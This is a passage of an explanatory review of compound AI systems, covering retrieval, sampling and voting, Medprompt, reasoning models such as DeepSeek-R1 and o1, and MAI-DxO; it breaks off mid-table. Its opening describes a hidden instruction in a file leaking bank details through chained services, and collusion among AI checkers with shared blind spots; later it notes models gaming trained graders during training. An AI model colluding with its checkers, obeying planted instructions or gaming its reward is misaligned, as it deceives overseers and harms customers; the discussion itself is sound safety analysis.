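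**Services that are safe separately can also be unsafe together.** Suppose one service can read customers' files but can't send email, while another can send email but can't open files. Each passes its own safety test. Once the first sends summaries to the second, a malicious instruction hidden in a file could get a customer's bank details into an outgoing message. Ten services have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, far more than anyone is likely to test thoroughly. Fixing the order makes oversight easier, because a ten-stage pipeline has only nine links. An agent that can call the services in any order loses much of that advantage.

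Drexler's hopes for mutual checking depend on the checkers being different from each other. His report lists five conditions that make collusion harder, and using one general model in every role weakens most of them:

| Condition that hinders collusion | Drexler's design | One general model in every role |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | Many separate systems | Many copies, likely to make similar choices |
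| Any one participant can expose it | Several independent critics | Critics may share the proposer's blind spots |
| Different histories and aims | Varied training and opposing goals | Same training, different instructions |
| One-off decisions, mostly hidden from others | Each system starts afresh | Still possible if copies share no memory |
| Little common knowledge of the situation | Each system gets only what its task needs | Inputs can differ, but background knowledge is the same |

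If five critics each catch 80% of misleading answers and their misses are independent, only about one misleading answer in 3,000 gets past all five. But if 5% of misleading answers fool every critic for the same reason, adding more critics cannot reduce the share that gets through below 5%. The mathematics problems that every model failed in Chen's 2026 test suggest that such shared blind spots are real, although those failures were mistakes rather than collusion. Drexler now argues that trust should come from a system's structure rather than from guarantees about each part. His argument is most convincing when some of the checks are ordinary code, such as a rule that blocks any payment above a set amount.

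## 2020 to early 2024: the case for systems over models

Drexler expected general ability to come from many narrow services. From 2020, researchers more often built systems by adding other parts to one language model. Several of these systems beat larger or more specialized models, and in early 2024 a group of researchers predicted that the design would last.

### Keeping facts outside the model

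A language model stores facts in its parameters, so updating them takes more training. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, kept the facts in a separate collection of text. Their system, which gave RAG its name, works in four steps:

1. Before any question arrives, the builders split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a network turns each passage into a vector.
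2. A second network turns the question into a vector, and a search finds the passages whose vectors match it best.
3. A language model reads the question together with each passage in turn and estimates how likely each answer is.
4. The system adds up these estimates, giving better-matching passages more weight.

As a formula, with the sum running over the retrieved passages:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

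Suppose the search returns two passages with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.9 after the first passage and 0.1 after the second, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The team trained the question network and the language model together, using only questions and answers. When a passage made the right answer more likely, training raised its weight. End-to-end training normally can't adjust a search engine, but here the passage weights came from a network that it could adjust. The passage vectors stayed fixed, and the search networks had already learned from labelled passages. Joint training still raised the score on one question set from 41.2% to 44.0%.

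On the Natural Questions test set, RAG got 44.5% of answers exactly right using a language model with 400 million parameters. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no search, got 34.5%, or 36.6% with extra training aimed at facts. On another set, WebQuestions, RAG beat the T5 with extra training by less than a percentage point.

RAG was also simpler than many earlier question-answering systems because it had no ranking stage and no separate stage for copying out the answer. On a fact-checking test, though, more complex pipelines trained on labelled evidence still scored higher, at 76.8% to RAG's 72.5%.

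The best argument for keeping the document collection separate from the model came from a test on 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. RAG named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 copy. When the copy and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% in one case and 4% in the other. Nobody retrained anything between these tests. Retrieval methods have changed a lot since, but even a much larger model has no information of its own about appointments made after its training.

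### Many attempts and a checker

Another way to get more from a model is to let it try repeatedly. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, the attempts are independent and a checker recognises every right answer, then *k* attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At 30% per attempt, ten attempts succeed 97.2% of the time.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, took this approach much further. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a model that writes up to a million programs for one problem. Half are in Python and half in C++, and random hints about topic and difficulty make them more varied. The system runs them all on the example tests in the problem statement and discards those that fail, about 99% of them.

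Thousands of programs can remain, many of them different ways of writing the same solution. A second model therefore generates new test inputs, and the system groups programs that give the same outputs. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Programs in large groups are more likely to be correct because correct programs behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

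In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode finished near the middle of the field on average. On a larger set of test problems, which included nearly all of the contest problems, it solved 16.4% with 1,000 programs per problem, 25.4% with 10,000 and 29.6% with 100,000. These gains are far smaller than the formula would give. If every batch of 1,000 programs had an independent 16.4% chance of solving each problem, a hundred batches would solve practically all of them.

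The gap exists partly because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest. It averages 30% with one attempt, and ten attempts with a perfect checker raise that only to 50%. AlphaCode's checker was also far from perfect, since a program can pass the few example tests and fail the hidden ones that decide the result. On about 10% of problems, no program passed even the examples.

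### When more votes lower accuracy

Many tasks have no test to run. A common substitute is to ask the model several times and take the most frequent answer. If a question has two possible answers, five votes give the right one when at least three of them are right:

P(right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

A majority vote over five attempts raises the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time to 68%, but lowers that of a model that is right 40% of the time to 32%. With a perfect checker, the weaker model would succeed 92% of the time in five attempts. The checker needs only one right answer to choose from, while voting works only if the right answer is the most common one.

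Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, used this to explain why extra calls can make a system worse. They call a question easy if unlimited votes would get it right, and hard if they would get it wrong. Take a test in which 60% of the questions are easy, with an 85% chance per call, and 40% are hard, with a 40% chance:

| Votes per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
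|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 21 | 99.99% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The first few votes help because the easy questions improve faster than the hard ones get worse. After that the easy questions have almost nothing left to gain. For a mixture like this one, the best number of votes is approximately

*K* = 2 log[α(2*p*₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2*p*₂))] / log[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]

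where α is the share of easy questions and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances per call on easy and hard ones. Here it gives 5.2, so five votes.

With a real model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, accuracy on 500 fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts also rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. On one hard claim, the model chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so adding votes made the wrong verdict almost certain to win. Having the model first throw out answers it judged wrong didn't prevent the decline.

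Chen and colleagues could predict the curve from a small number of calls, so a builder can choose the number of votes in advance. But the right number depends on the model and the mix of questions, so it may change with a new model.

### Copies with different instructions

In voting, every copy of a model usually gets the same question. A builder can also give the copies different prompts and combine their outputs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) shows when this produces outputs that no single prompt could.

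In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to compile a reading list covering complexity theory and macroeconomics, but the prompts could name only the broader fields of computer science theory and economics. Merging the lists from two prompts gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest result from a single prompt was 74% and 0%. When a prompt could name the narrow topics, one call reached 52% and 51% (a paper can count towards both), so the second call had been compensating for vague instructions.

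Keeping only what the copies have in common can instead remove errors that a single copy can't avoid. Suppose a model can't write a good list of papers without including some irrelevant ones. Two differently prompted copies may include different irrelevant papers, in which case keeping only the papers on both lists removes them.

That benefit exists only because the model has a weakness. Within their mathematical framework, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that taking the overlap adds nothing once a model can produce any combination of qualities. Merging different outputs can still help if builders can't express everything they want in one prompt. Better models may therefore make agreement between copies less valuable without removing the reason to divide up a job. But the theory treats each prompt's output as fixed, so it leaves out the random mistakes that voting corrects when it lifts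 60% to 68%.

### Medprompt

Medprompt, a Microsoft system from November 2023, combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with example search, answer checking and voting. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced it, examines whether a general model could beat models trained for medicine.

1. GPT-4 works through practice questions with known answers and writes out its reasoning. The system keeps the reasoning only if the final answer is right.
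2. When a new exam question arrives, a search finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with their saved reasoning.
3. GPT-4 reasons through the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

The shuffling matters because GPT-4 sometimes favoured an option for its position in the list.

GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the team added the techniques one at a time, written reasoning contributed 3.4 points, and putting examples in the prompt and voting over shuffled options contributed 2.2 each. These contributions depend on the order in which the techniques are added. With twenty examples and eleven votes, the score rose only to 90.6%.

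GPT-4 also scored higher with examples of reasoning it had written itself than with examples written by medical experts (86.9% against 83.8% in a simpler set-up). Nothing in the method was specific to medicine. On exams in fields such as law, accounting and nursing, Medprompt raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt, compared with 7.1 on the medical tests.

Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, scored 86.5%. Medprompt, which used a general model, scored higher with fewer calls. People often cite this comparison as a victory for systems over models, but both were compound systems, since Med-PaLM 2 used as many as 44 calls per question. Medprompt's result is therefore evidence for adding components outside the model, and also evidence against specialist models. Later models trained to reason at length made much of Medprompt's chain of steps unnecessary.

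Nori and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the questions were in GPT-4's training data, and they cautioned that a multiple-choice exam doesn't test most of what doctors do.

### Cheap models first

Voting spends more money to get a better answer. A cascade saves money by trying a cheap model first and sending on only the requests it can't settle. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per request and settles 70% of them, and a model that costs 20 takes the rest. Every request pays for the cheap model, so the average cost is

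1 + 0.30 × 20 = 7

The cascade costs 65% less than sending everything to the expensive model. A router that picked the right model would cost slightly less, 6.7, but it would have to choose before either model had answered. At these prices, a cascade saves money if the cheap model handles more than 5% of requests on its own.

The difficult part of a cascade is deciding which of the cheap model's answers to accept. Suppose a cascade accepts them on 70% of requests and sends the rest to an expensive model. If the expensive model would be right on 97% of the first group and 80% of the second, it would score 91.9% on its own. The cascade matches that score if the accepted answers are also right 97% of the time. Its score falls to 85.6% if they are right 88% of the time and rises to 93.3% if they are right 99% of the time.

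FrugalGPT (2023) learns from a small set of examples which model to send each request to. According to Zaharia and colleagues, some of whom built it, FrugalGPT can match the best single service at up to 90% lower cost, or be up to 4% more accurate at the same cost. The saving depends on how many requests are easy.

### Tuning a whole pipeline

A system with many parts has many prompts, and improving one prompt can make the next work less well. DSPy, a programming framework that began at Stanford, tunes the prompts together. The builder describes each stage by its inputs and outputs, such as "user question → search query", and supplies test cases and a way to score the final result.

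For the home insurer, the test cases might be 200 old letters with approved replies. DSPy runs the whole pipeline on them and records what each stage received and produced. If the final reply to a letter scores well, DSPy can add the records from that run to the stages' prompts as worked examples. The search stage then gets examples of useful queries, even though nobody labelled any query as good or bad. Lee and colleagues describe a later method, MIPRO, that also tunes the written instructions. It estimates statistically which combinations of instructions and examples will score well, and updates the estimate after each trial.

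DSPy uses the final score to guide every stage, which partly solves a problem with the old speech pipelines, where each stage was optimized for its own target. But DSPy usually changes only the prompts, whereas joint training adjusts every parameter. DSPy can also retrain the models on the saved records. A good final answer doesn't prove that every stage did well. If the drafting model answers well despite a poor search query, DSPy may use that query as an example. Medprompt has the same weakness, since faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer.

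Other methods use written criticism instead of a score. In TextGrad, one language model reviews the final output, and other models turn the review into suggested changes for each prompt. Lee and colleagues note that such methods have little theoretical basis and can be expensive when they call commercial models.

### The Berkeley essay of February 2024

Zaharia and colleagues brought these examples together in their essay. They also reported that, according to colleagues at the software company Databricks, 60% of applications built on language models used some form of RAG and 30% used chains of several steps. They gave four reasons for the trend:

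- **Better results for the money.** On some tasks, engineering a system improves results more cheaply than training a larger model, and it takes less time.
- **Current and private data.** A trained model's knowledge is fixed. A system can look up today's information, and it can limit each user to the files that person may open.
- **Control and trust.** Training can't guarantee that a model will avoid a behaviour, but a system can filter the output, cite sources or check facts.
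- **Adjustable cost and quality.** Code suggestions have to be cheap, so a product may use small models. Someone who needs a legal opinion might gladly pay a few dollars for a better answer than a few cents can buy.

The essay illustrates its first reason with a hypothetical example in which the best model solves 30% of programming contest problems and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%, while a system that samples and tests many programs might reach 80%. The essay cites AlphaCode as support, but the 2022 version solved at most 34.2% of problems, even with a million programs per problem. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, did as well as a contestant at the 85th percentile, which is a ranking and not a share of problems solved.

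Some of the essay's other evidence compares results obtained with different methods. Google's Gemini scored 90.04% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a method that samples 32 answers, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a simple prompt containing five examples. With that kind of prompt, Gemini scored 83.7%. Sampling clearly helped Gemini, but comparing 90.04% with 86.4% doesn't separate the quality of the model from the quality of the system.

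The essay predicted that compound systems would remain the best way to get high quality and reliability, even as models improved. Its four reasons don't support this equally well. The first depends on how fast models improve and on whether training can give them what the system adds. The second and third depend much less on that, because a more capable model still needs current data and still shouldn't control whose files it can read. The fourth holds as long as models differ in price and extra computation improves answers.

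The essay left open whether ordinary code or a model should direct the work, and it did not predict that fixed pipelines would last. Its examples included ChatGPT Plus, in which the model decides when to use a tool. Several of its authors had built DSPy or FrugalGPT, so they had a stake in the prediction. One of them, Jared Quincy Davis, was still arguing in July 2025 that combinations of models could be faster, cheaper and more accurate than a single model, in TWIML AI's *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis* (2025).

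### Khattab's reply to the bitter lesson

If general methods eventually beat human knowledge of a task, as Sutton's essay argues, a carefully designed pipeline seems like wasted effort. Omar Khattab, who co-wrote the Berkeley essay and works on DSPy, answered this objection in a 2025 conference talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Engineering AI Systems That Endure the Bitter Lesson*.

Khattab first argues that Sutton was writing about how to maximise intelligence, whereas people write software to get reliable systems they can control. He says this is why people still write software even though the world already has eight billion general intelligences. He describes engineering as "subtracting agency and subtracting intelligence in exactly the right places".

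He does accept part of the lesson. He thinks human knowledge does harm when engineers build it in too early and in too much detail. His example is code that computes a square root by shifting bits in a way that suits one old machine. That code may be slow or wrong on a new machine, whereas a program that only specifies a square root benefits from the upgrade.

Khattab thinks most prompts mix the actual task with tricks that happened to work on last year's model, instructions to reason in a certain way, and formatting rules, all in a single block of text. He would separate these, using plain language to describe the task, tests to define success, and code to control the tools and where information may go. The model, the reasoning method and the tuning method could then each be replaced.

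This defence of compound systems concedes a lot. Khattab expects particular models and methods to expire faster than ever, so Medprompt's five shuffled votes could fall out of use without contradicting him. The comparison with people is also weaker than it sounds, because companies use software but also give employees whole jobs without writing down every step. The need for some control therefore doesn't determine how many stages a system should have.

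His advice is to invest in "essential control flow", but it is hard to say what counts as essential. One of his arguments for code is that neural networks are bad at reliably chaining operations together, which better models could change. Another is that private information must not reach the wrong place. However good its model becomes, the insurer will want code that keeps one customer's file out of another customer's reply, but it may not need code telling the model to search before writing.

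## Late 2024 and 2025: models trained to do the work of the stages

Medprompt used outside code to make GPT-4 reason in writing, follow good examples and settle on an answer by vote. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, with no such code around it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to break down hard steps, correct its mistakes and change approach when one wasn't working through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely.

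OpenAI gave few details of the method. The fullest early account came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Rewarding only the final answer

DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and a set of questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The training of the first version, R1-Zero, repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
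2. Ordinary code marks the attempts. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs a program on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to attempts that follow the required format.
3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with those of the other 15.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

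The comparison in step 3 is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0 (ignoring the format reward). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

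The reasoning is not graded, but an attempt in which the model corrects a mistake partway through is more likely to end in the right answer, so training makes such corrections more common. R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

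Compound systems had used a separate planning stage, critic and retry loop, and R1-Zero did the work of all three in one long output. AlphaCode ran tests on every new problem. DeepSeek still needed checks, but ran them during training, on about 5.3 million attempts, so users got a model that could answer without a test suite.

The method works best on tasks such as mathematics and code, where fixed rules can check the results. Such rules can't grade an essay or a business plan. DeepSeek avoided using trained models to grade the reasoning tasks because a model under heavy training learns to exploit such graders. R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

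Fixing this took several stages of training, though the result, the full R1, runs as a single model. DeepSeek collected thousands of conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning, trained on a selection of the model's own outputs together with more general material, and ran reinforcement learning again. The last round used trained graders for helpfulness and safety, but added the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led the model to game them.

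### Learning when to use a tool

Developers next trained models to choose tools. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and the smaller o4-mini how and when to call them. If a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, the model can search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. The model chooses the order of these steps, which a person would have fixed in advance in a pipeline.

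The search engine and the code interpreter stayed outside the model, so the model and its tools together were still a compound AI system by the Berkeley definition. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches o3 and o4-mini* quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying at the launch, "These aren't just models. They're really AI systems."

Training a model to use tools is harder than training it to solve equations. If an agent runs five searches, four of them useful, and then misreads the last page, a reward based only on the final answer discourages all five. Live websites make training harder still because they time out or change between attempts. The survey by Sang and colleagues describes two responses. Some researchers reward individual steps. Others train only the part that plans and leave the tool calls to a fixed component. The survey describes this second approach as a trend back towards modular training.

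### How strong is the case in *Beyond Pipelines*?

In the survey's terms, R1 and o3 are steps from pipeline-based agents, which hand-written logic constrains, towards model-native ones, in which the model itself is the agent. Sang and colleagues argue that a prompt with worked examples gets a model to imitate a pattern, which fails when a question is unlike the examples. Ordinary text rarely includes full reasoning steps, and people can't write enough of them to train on, but reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own. R1 is good evidence for this in mathematics and code.

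There is little evidence for a wider shift. The survey's overview tables give each method's task, date and type of developer, but no scores, so they can't show that a model-native agent beats a pipeline built on the same model. The survey also uses the label "model-native" loosely. Five of the 14 research systems it lists under that label use several agents, and one of them, WebThinker, uses a second language model to summarise web pages. That doesn't fit a definition in which the agent and the model are the same thing.

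The forecast that designed pipelines will fade by 2027 is based mostly on an analogy with the web, where standard services replaced hand-coded pages. The survey cites a LinkedIn post for the opposing view that working agents are 90% engineering.

Memory is a useful test because it was the third ability, after planning and tool use, that the survey expected models to absorb. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), published two months later, gives the same account but says only that fully trained memory may eventually dominate. *HEAMS* (November 2026), a framework for testing agents' memory, still has a separate memory system. The harness can look up and save memories at fixed points in each turn, or offer these operations as tools and let the model choose. The model can therefore take over the decision to remember something while the memories stay outside it. *Mint-Agent* (2026), which introduces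 models for financial work, similarly gives the model more of the decisions but still requires the harness to keep records, limit actions and expose failures.

### Medprompt's stages, with and without o1

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) contains the kind of before-and-after comparison that the survey lacks. Microsoft's Medprompt team gave o1-preview a plain prompt and compared its results with earlier ones, including those from GPT-4 Turbo running every stage of Medprompt.

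| Test | GPT-4 Turbo, five fixed examples | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | GPT-4o, plain prompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing questions | 81.4% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 87.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA, a larger question set | 72.4% | 79.1% | 76.4% | 83.9% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 86.4% | 95.8% | 89.1% | 93.6% |

On the US questions, o1-preview made fewer than half as many errors as the whole Medprompt system, though Medprompt still did better in clinical knowledge. The Japanese exam took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the model's result on that exam.

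The team then added Medprompt's techniques back one at a time. Worked examples, which had helped GPT-4, lowered o1-preview's score on the US questions and slightly lowered its average score across the tests. o1-preview didn't need instructions to reason step by step, and OpenAI advised against them. Voting over shuffled answer options still helped on every test. This makes sense because o1-preview's answers still vary from run to run, even though it was trained to reason.

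At October 2024 prices, o1-preview was cheaper and more accurate than Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, but the newer GPT-4o offered cheaper options. Answering all the US questions cost about $5 for 88% accuracy with GPT-4o and worked examples, $50 for 92% with GPT-4o and Medprompt, and $500 for 96% with five votes from o1-preview. A clinic with a fixed budget could still have had good reason to keep the stages.

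The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning training, since o1-preview may differ from GPT-4 Turbo in other ways. Scores on the US test were also close to the ceiling, because some of its questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

### From formal provers to plain English at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points, and asks for full proofs. Code that compares final answers can't mark a proof, so Google DeepMind's 2024 entry used formal languages, in which software can check every step. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof combined a language model with a search method and wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a program that derives geometric facts. According to the company's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International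 Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the two systems solved four problems for 28 points, one point short of gold, and took up to three days on some of them.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems for 35 points, a gold-medal score. Both worked in ordinary language from start to finish, within the contestants' time limit. In each case, one general model did the work of both DeepMind systems, without translators or a formal prover.

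Some of the sampling remained. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement describes "parallel thinking", in which Gemini explores several solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Gemini also received general hints on olympiad problems and had access to a collection of good solutions. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering. Neither announcement gives the number of attempts per problem.

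Huang and Yang (2025) measured the effect of outside checking on the same six problems in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. In an earlier test by the benchmarking project MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, had earned 31.6% of the marks. The model wrote 32 attempts at each problem and compared them in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked only the winner. Huang and Yang instead had the model draft a proof, look for errors and rewrite the proof until it passed repeated checks, and it solved five of the six problems. The checker was the same model with different instructions, so the gain came from how the calls were organised.

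In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their systems had earned full marks on that year's contest paper, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. We can't tell from a perfect score how many drafts a system wrote or what checked them, so the results are weak evidence about whether outside steps are needed.

OpenAI had published more detail about o1, and there the value of extra attempts depended on the task:

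| Test | One attempt | Vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| AIME 2024, o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| Graduate-level science, GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| Graduate-level science, o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On the AIME problems, voting helped the stronger model more, and a trained scoring program that picked from 1,000 attempts raised o1's score to 93%. On the science questions, voting had almost stopped helping. Voting also raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 77.9% to 86.7%.

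Selection mattered in programming too. A version of o1 with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the submissions using test cases and a scoring program, and would have averaged 156 if they had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, above the gold threshold. But that result relied on the contest's grader to identify the correct programs, and few real tasks have such a grader.

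### One model playing five doctors

By 2025 Microsoft's medical team had also made the best argument for keeping some structure outside the model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into a benchmark that resembles a consultation. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Each visit and test adds to the total cost. A language model with the full case file provides only the information the system asks for, and generates plausible results for tests that the original article didn't report. Another model grades the diagnosis.

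The team's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases. Another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and a fourth looks for cheaper options. The last checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees on its next action. These are the results with o3:

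| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a final panel choosing | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are for visits and medical tests. Running the model cost around 15 cents per case, so there was little reason to limit calls to it.

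In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The single panel correctly diagnosed about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reduction in cost was significant, as was the accuracy gain from using several panels. Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with the largest gains for weaker models. This suggests that better models will need less help to reach the right diagnosis. It doesn't suggest that they will need less help to control costs, since o3 was the most accurate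 model when working alone but also had the highest costs.

However, the comparison put the models working alone at a disadvantage, because their short prompt called for enough questions and tests but didn't mention cost. A single agent instructed to avoid unnecessary tests might have closed much of the gap. The results therefore show that o3 performs better with instructions to weigh costs and doubt its first idea, but not that five roles are needed for this improvement.

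The test also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure false alarms. o3 itself did the grading, though its marks agreed well with those of physicians in a sample. Microsoft's best-known comparison, with 21 doctors who averaged 20%, is weak because the doctors were all generalists and couldn't use search engines, reference books or colleagues. But the advantage over the models alone held up on 56 recent cases that the team had set aside during development.

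### Methods that move from systems into models

Written reasoning began as an instruction in the prompt, and OpenAI later trained it into o1. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) treat this as one of four routes by which AI improves. New models lead to better models or make new systems possible, and new systems lead to better systems or get absorbed into models. Only the last route bears on whether compound designs are transitional.

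Besides o1, they give three main examples:

- **AlphaGo.** DeepMind's 2016 Go program used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero merged them into one in 2017 and beat its predecessor 100 games to 0. It surpassed earlier versions after 72 hours of training on four specialised chips.
- **Retrieval.** OneGen, from researchers at Ant Group, uses one model both to find passages and to write the answer, where RAG normally uses two.
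- **Safety.** Researchers first steered models by adding separately computed adjustments, called control vectors, while the model ran. They later trained a similar effect into the model, as "circuit breakers" that interrupt harmful output.

The strength of these examples as evidence varies. AlphaGo Zero also learned without records of human games, so its success can't all be credited to the merger, and it still searched through possible moves as it played. OneGen still needs an outside collection of documents, and Schiestle and Imbrie found no evidence of wide adoption. In both cases the trained parts merged, but an outside part remained separate. The examples were also selected because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often absorption happens without a count of the methods that never moved into a model.

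The report describes the process as a cycle, which is a better description than a one-way change from systems to models. People build new systems around a stronger model, and some of what they build becomes training material for the next model. MAI-DxO fits this pattern because it added debate and cost control to o3, which had already learned to reason step by step.

Researchers have also tried to train a single model to reproduce that kind of debate. Sang and colleagues describe two distillation methods, MAGDi and Chain-of-Agents, that train a single model on records of several agents working together. A model trained on MAI-DxO's discussions might learn to question its first diagnosis without a panel. It would still need the patient's test results and the hospital's current prices, which earlier training can't supply.

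## Retrieval from 2023 to 2026

Models have to get test results, current prices and most company documents from outside. In the early years of chatbots, builders had little choice about how to supply this information. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at first accepted only about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words, so a program had to select a few passages for it to read. Most builders used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They stored the passages' vectors, also called embeddings, in a special database and often used a ranking model to reorder the search results.

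By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a million tokens. AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes how the old recipe became the "hello world" of applied language models and supported an industry of database vendors and consultants. Its full title names two alternatives to the vector database. One is long input, which means sending the model everything without searching first. The other is grep, a decades-old command that finds every line containing a given string, which a model can run itself.

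### What a million tokens costs

The table compares the input price of a million tokens with that of five retrieved passages of 500 tokens each. It uses the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the rates that Google Cloud lists from December 1, 2026.

| Model | Million tokens, full price | Million tokens, from cache | Five passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
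| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $0.01 |

At full price, sending everything costs 400 times as much as sending five passages. Caching reduces this to 10 or 20 times as much. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt, so the next request that begins with the same text costs less.

Someone has to pay to fill the cache first. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets the charge at 1.25 times the input price for storage lasting five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. For a million tokens on Fable 5.2, an hour's storage would cost $16, so with *n* questions in that hour the average cost per question is

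(16 + 0.20 × (*n* − 1)) / *n*

That comes to $1.78 per question with ten questions, 36 cents with a hundred and 22 cents with a thousand. Retrieval stays at two cents per question, plus a small search fee (OpenAI charges a quarter of a cent).

The discount also requires many questions about the same text, but each of the home insurer's customers has a separate file. At 500 words a page, two hundred pages are about 133,000 tokens, which cost $1.07 to read once on Fable 5.2. Caching one customer's file doesn't reduce the cost of answering the next customer's question.

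Long input is getting cheaper, though. In September 2026 OpenAI still charged double for long prompts on its GPT-6 models, but its November price list has no such surcharge. A dollar per question is too much for a busy help desk but trivial for a lawyer reviewing a merger, so the choice between retrieval and long input doesn't depend on cost alone.

### Accuracy with everything in the prompt

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough of the recent comparisons, tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,124 questions about 103 novels in English and Chinese. It excluded any question that at least one of four leading models could answer without the book. Each model answered the questions in three ways: with the three passages that best matched the question, with up to eight searches of its own, and with the whole novel in the prompt.

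| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
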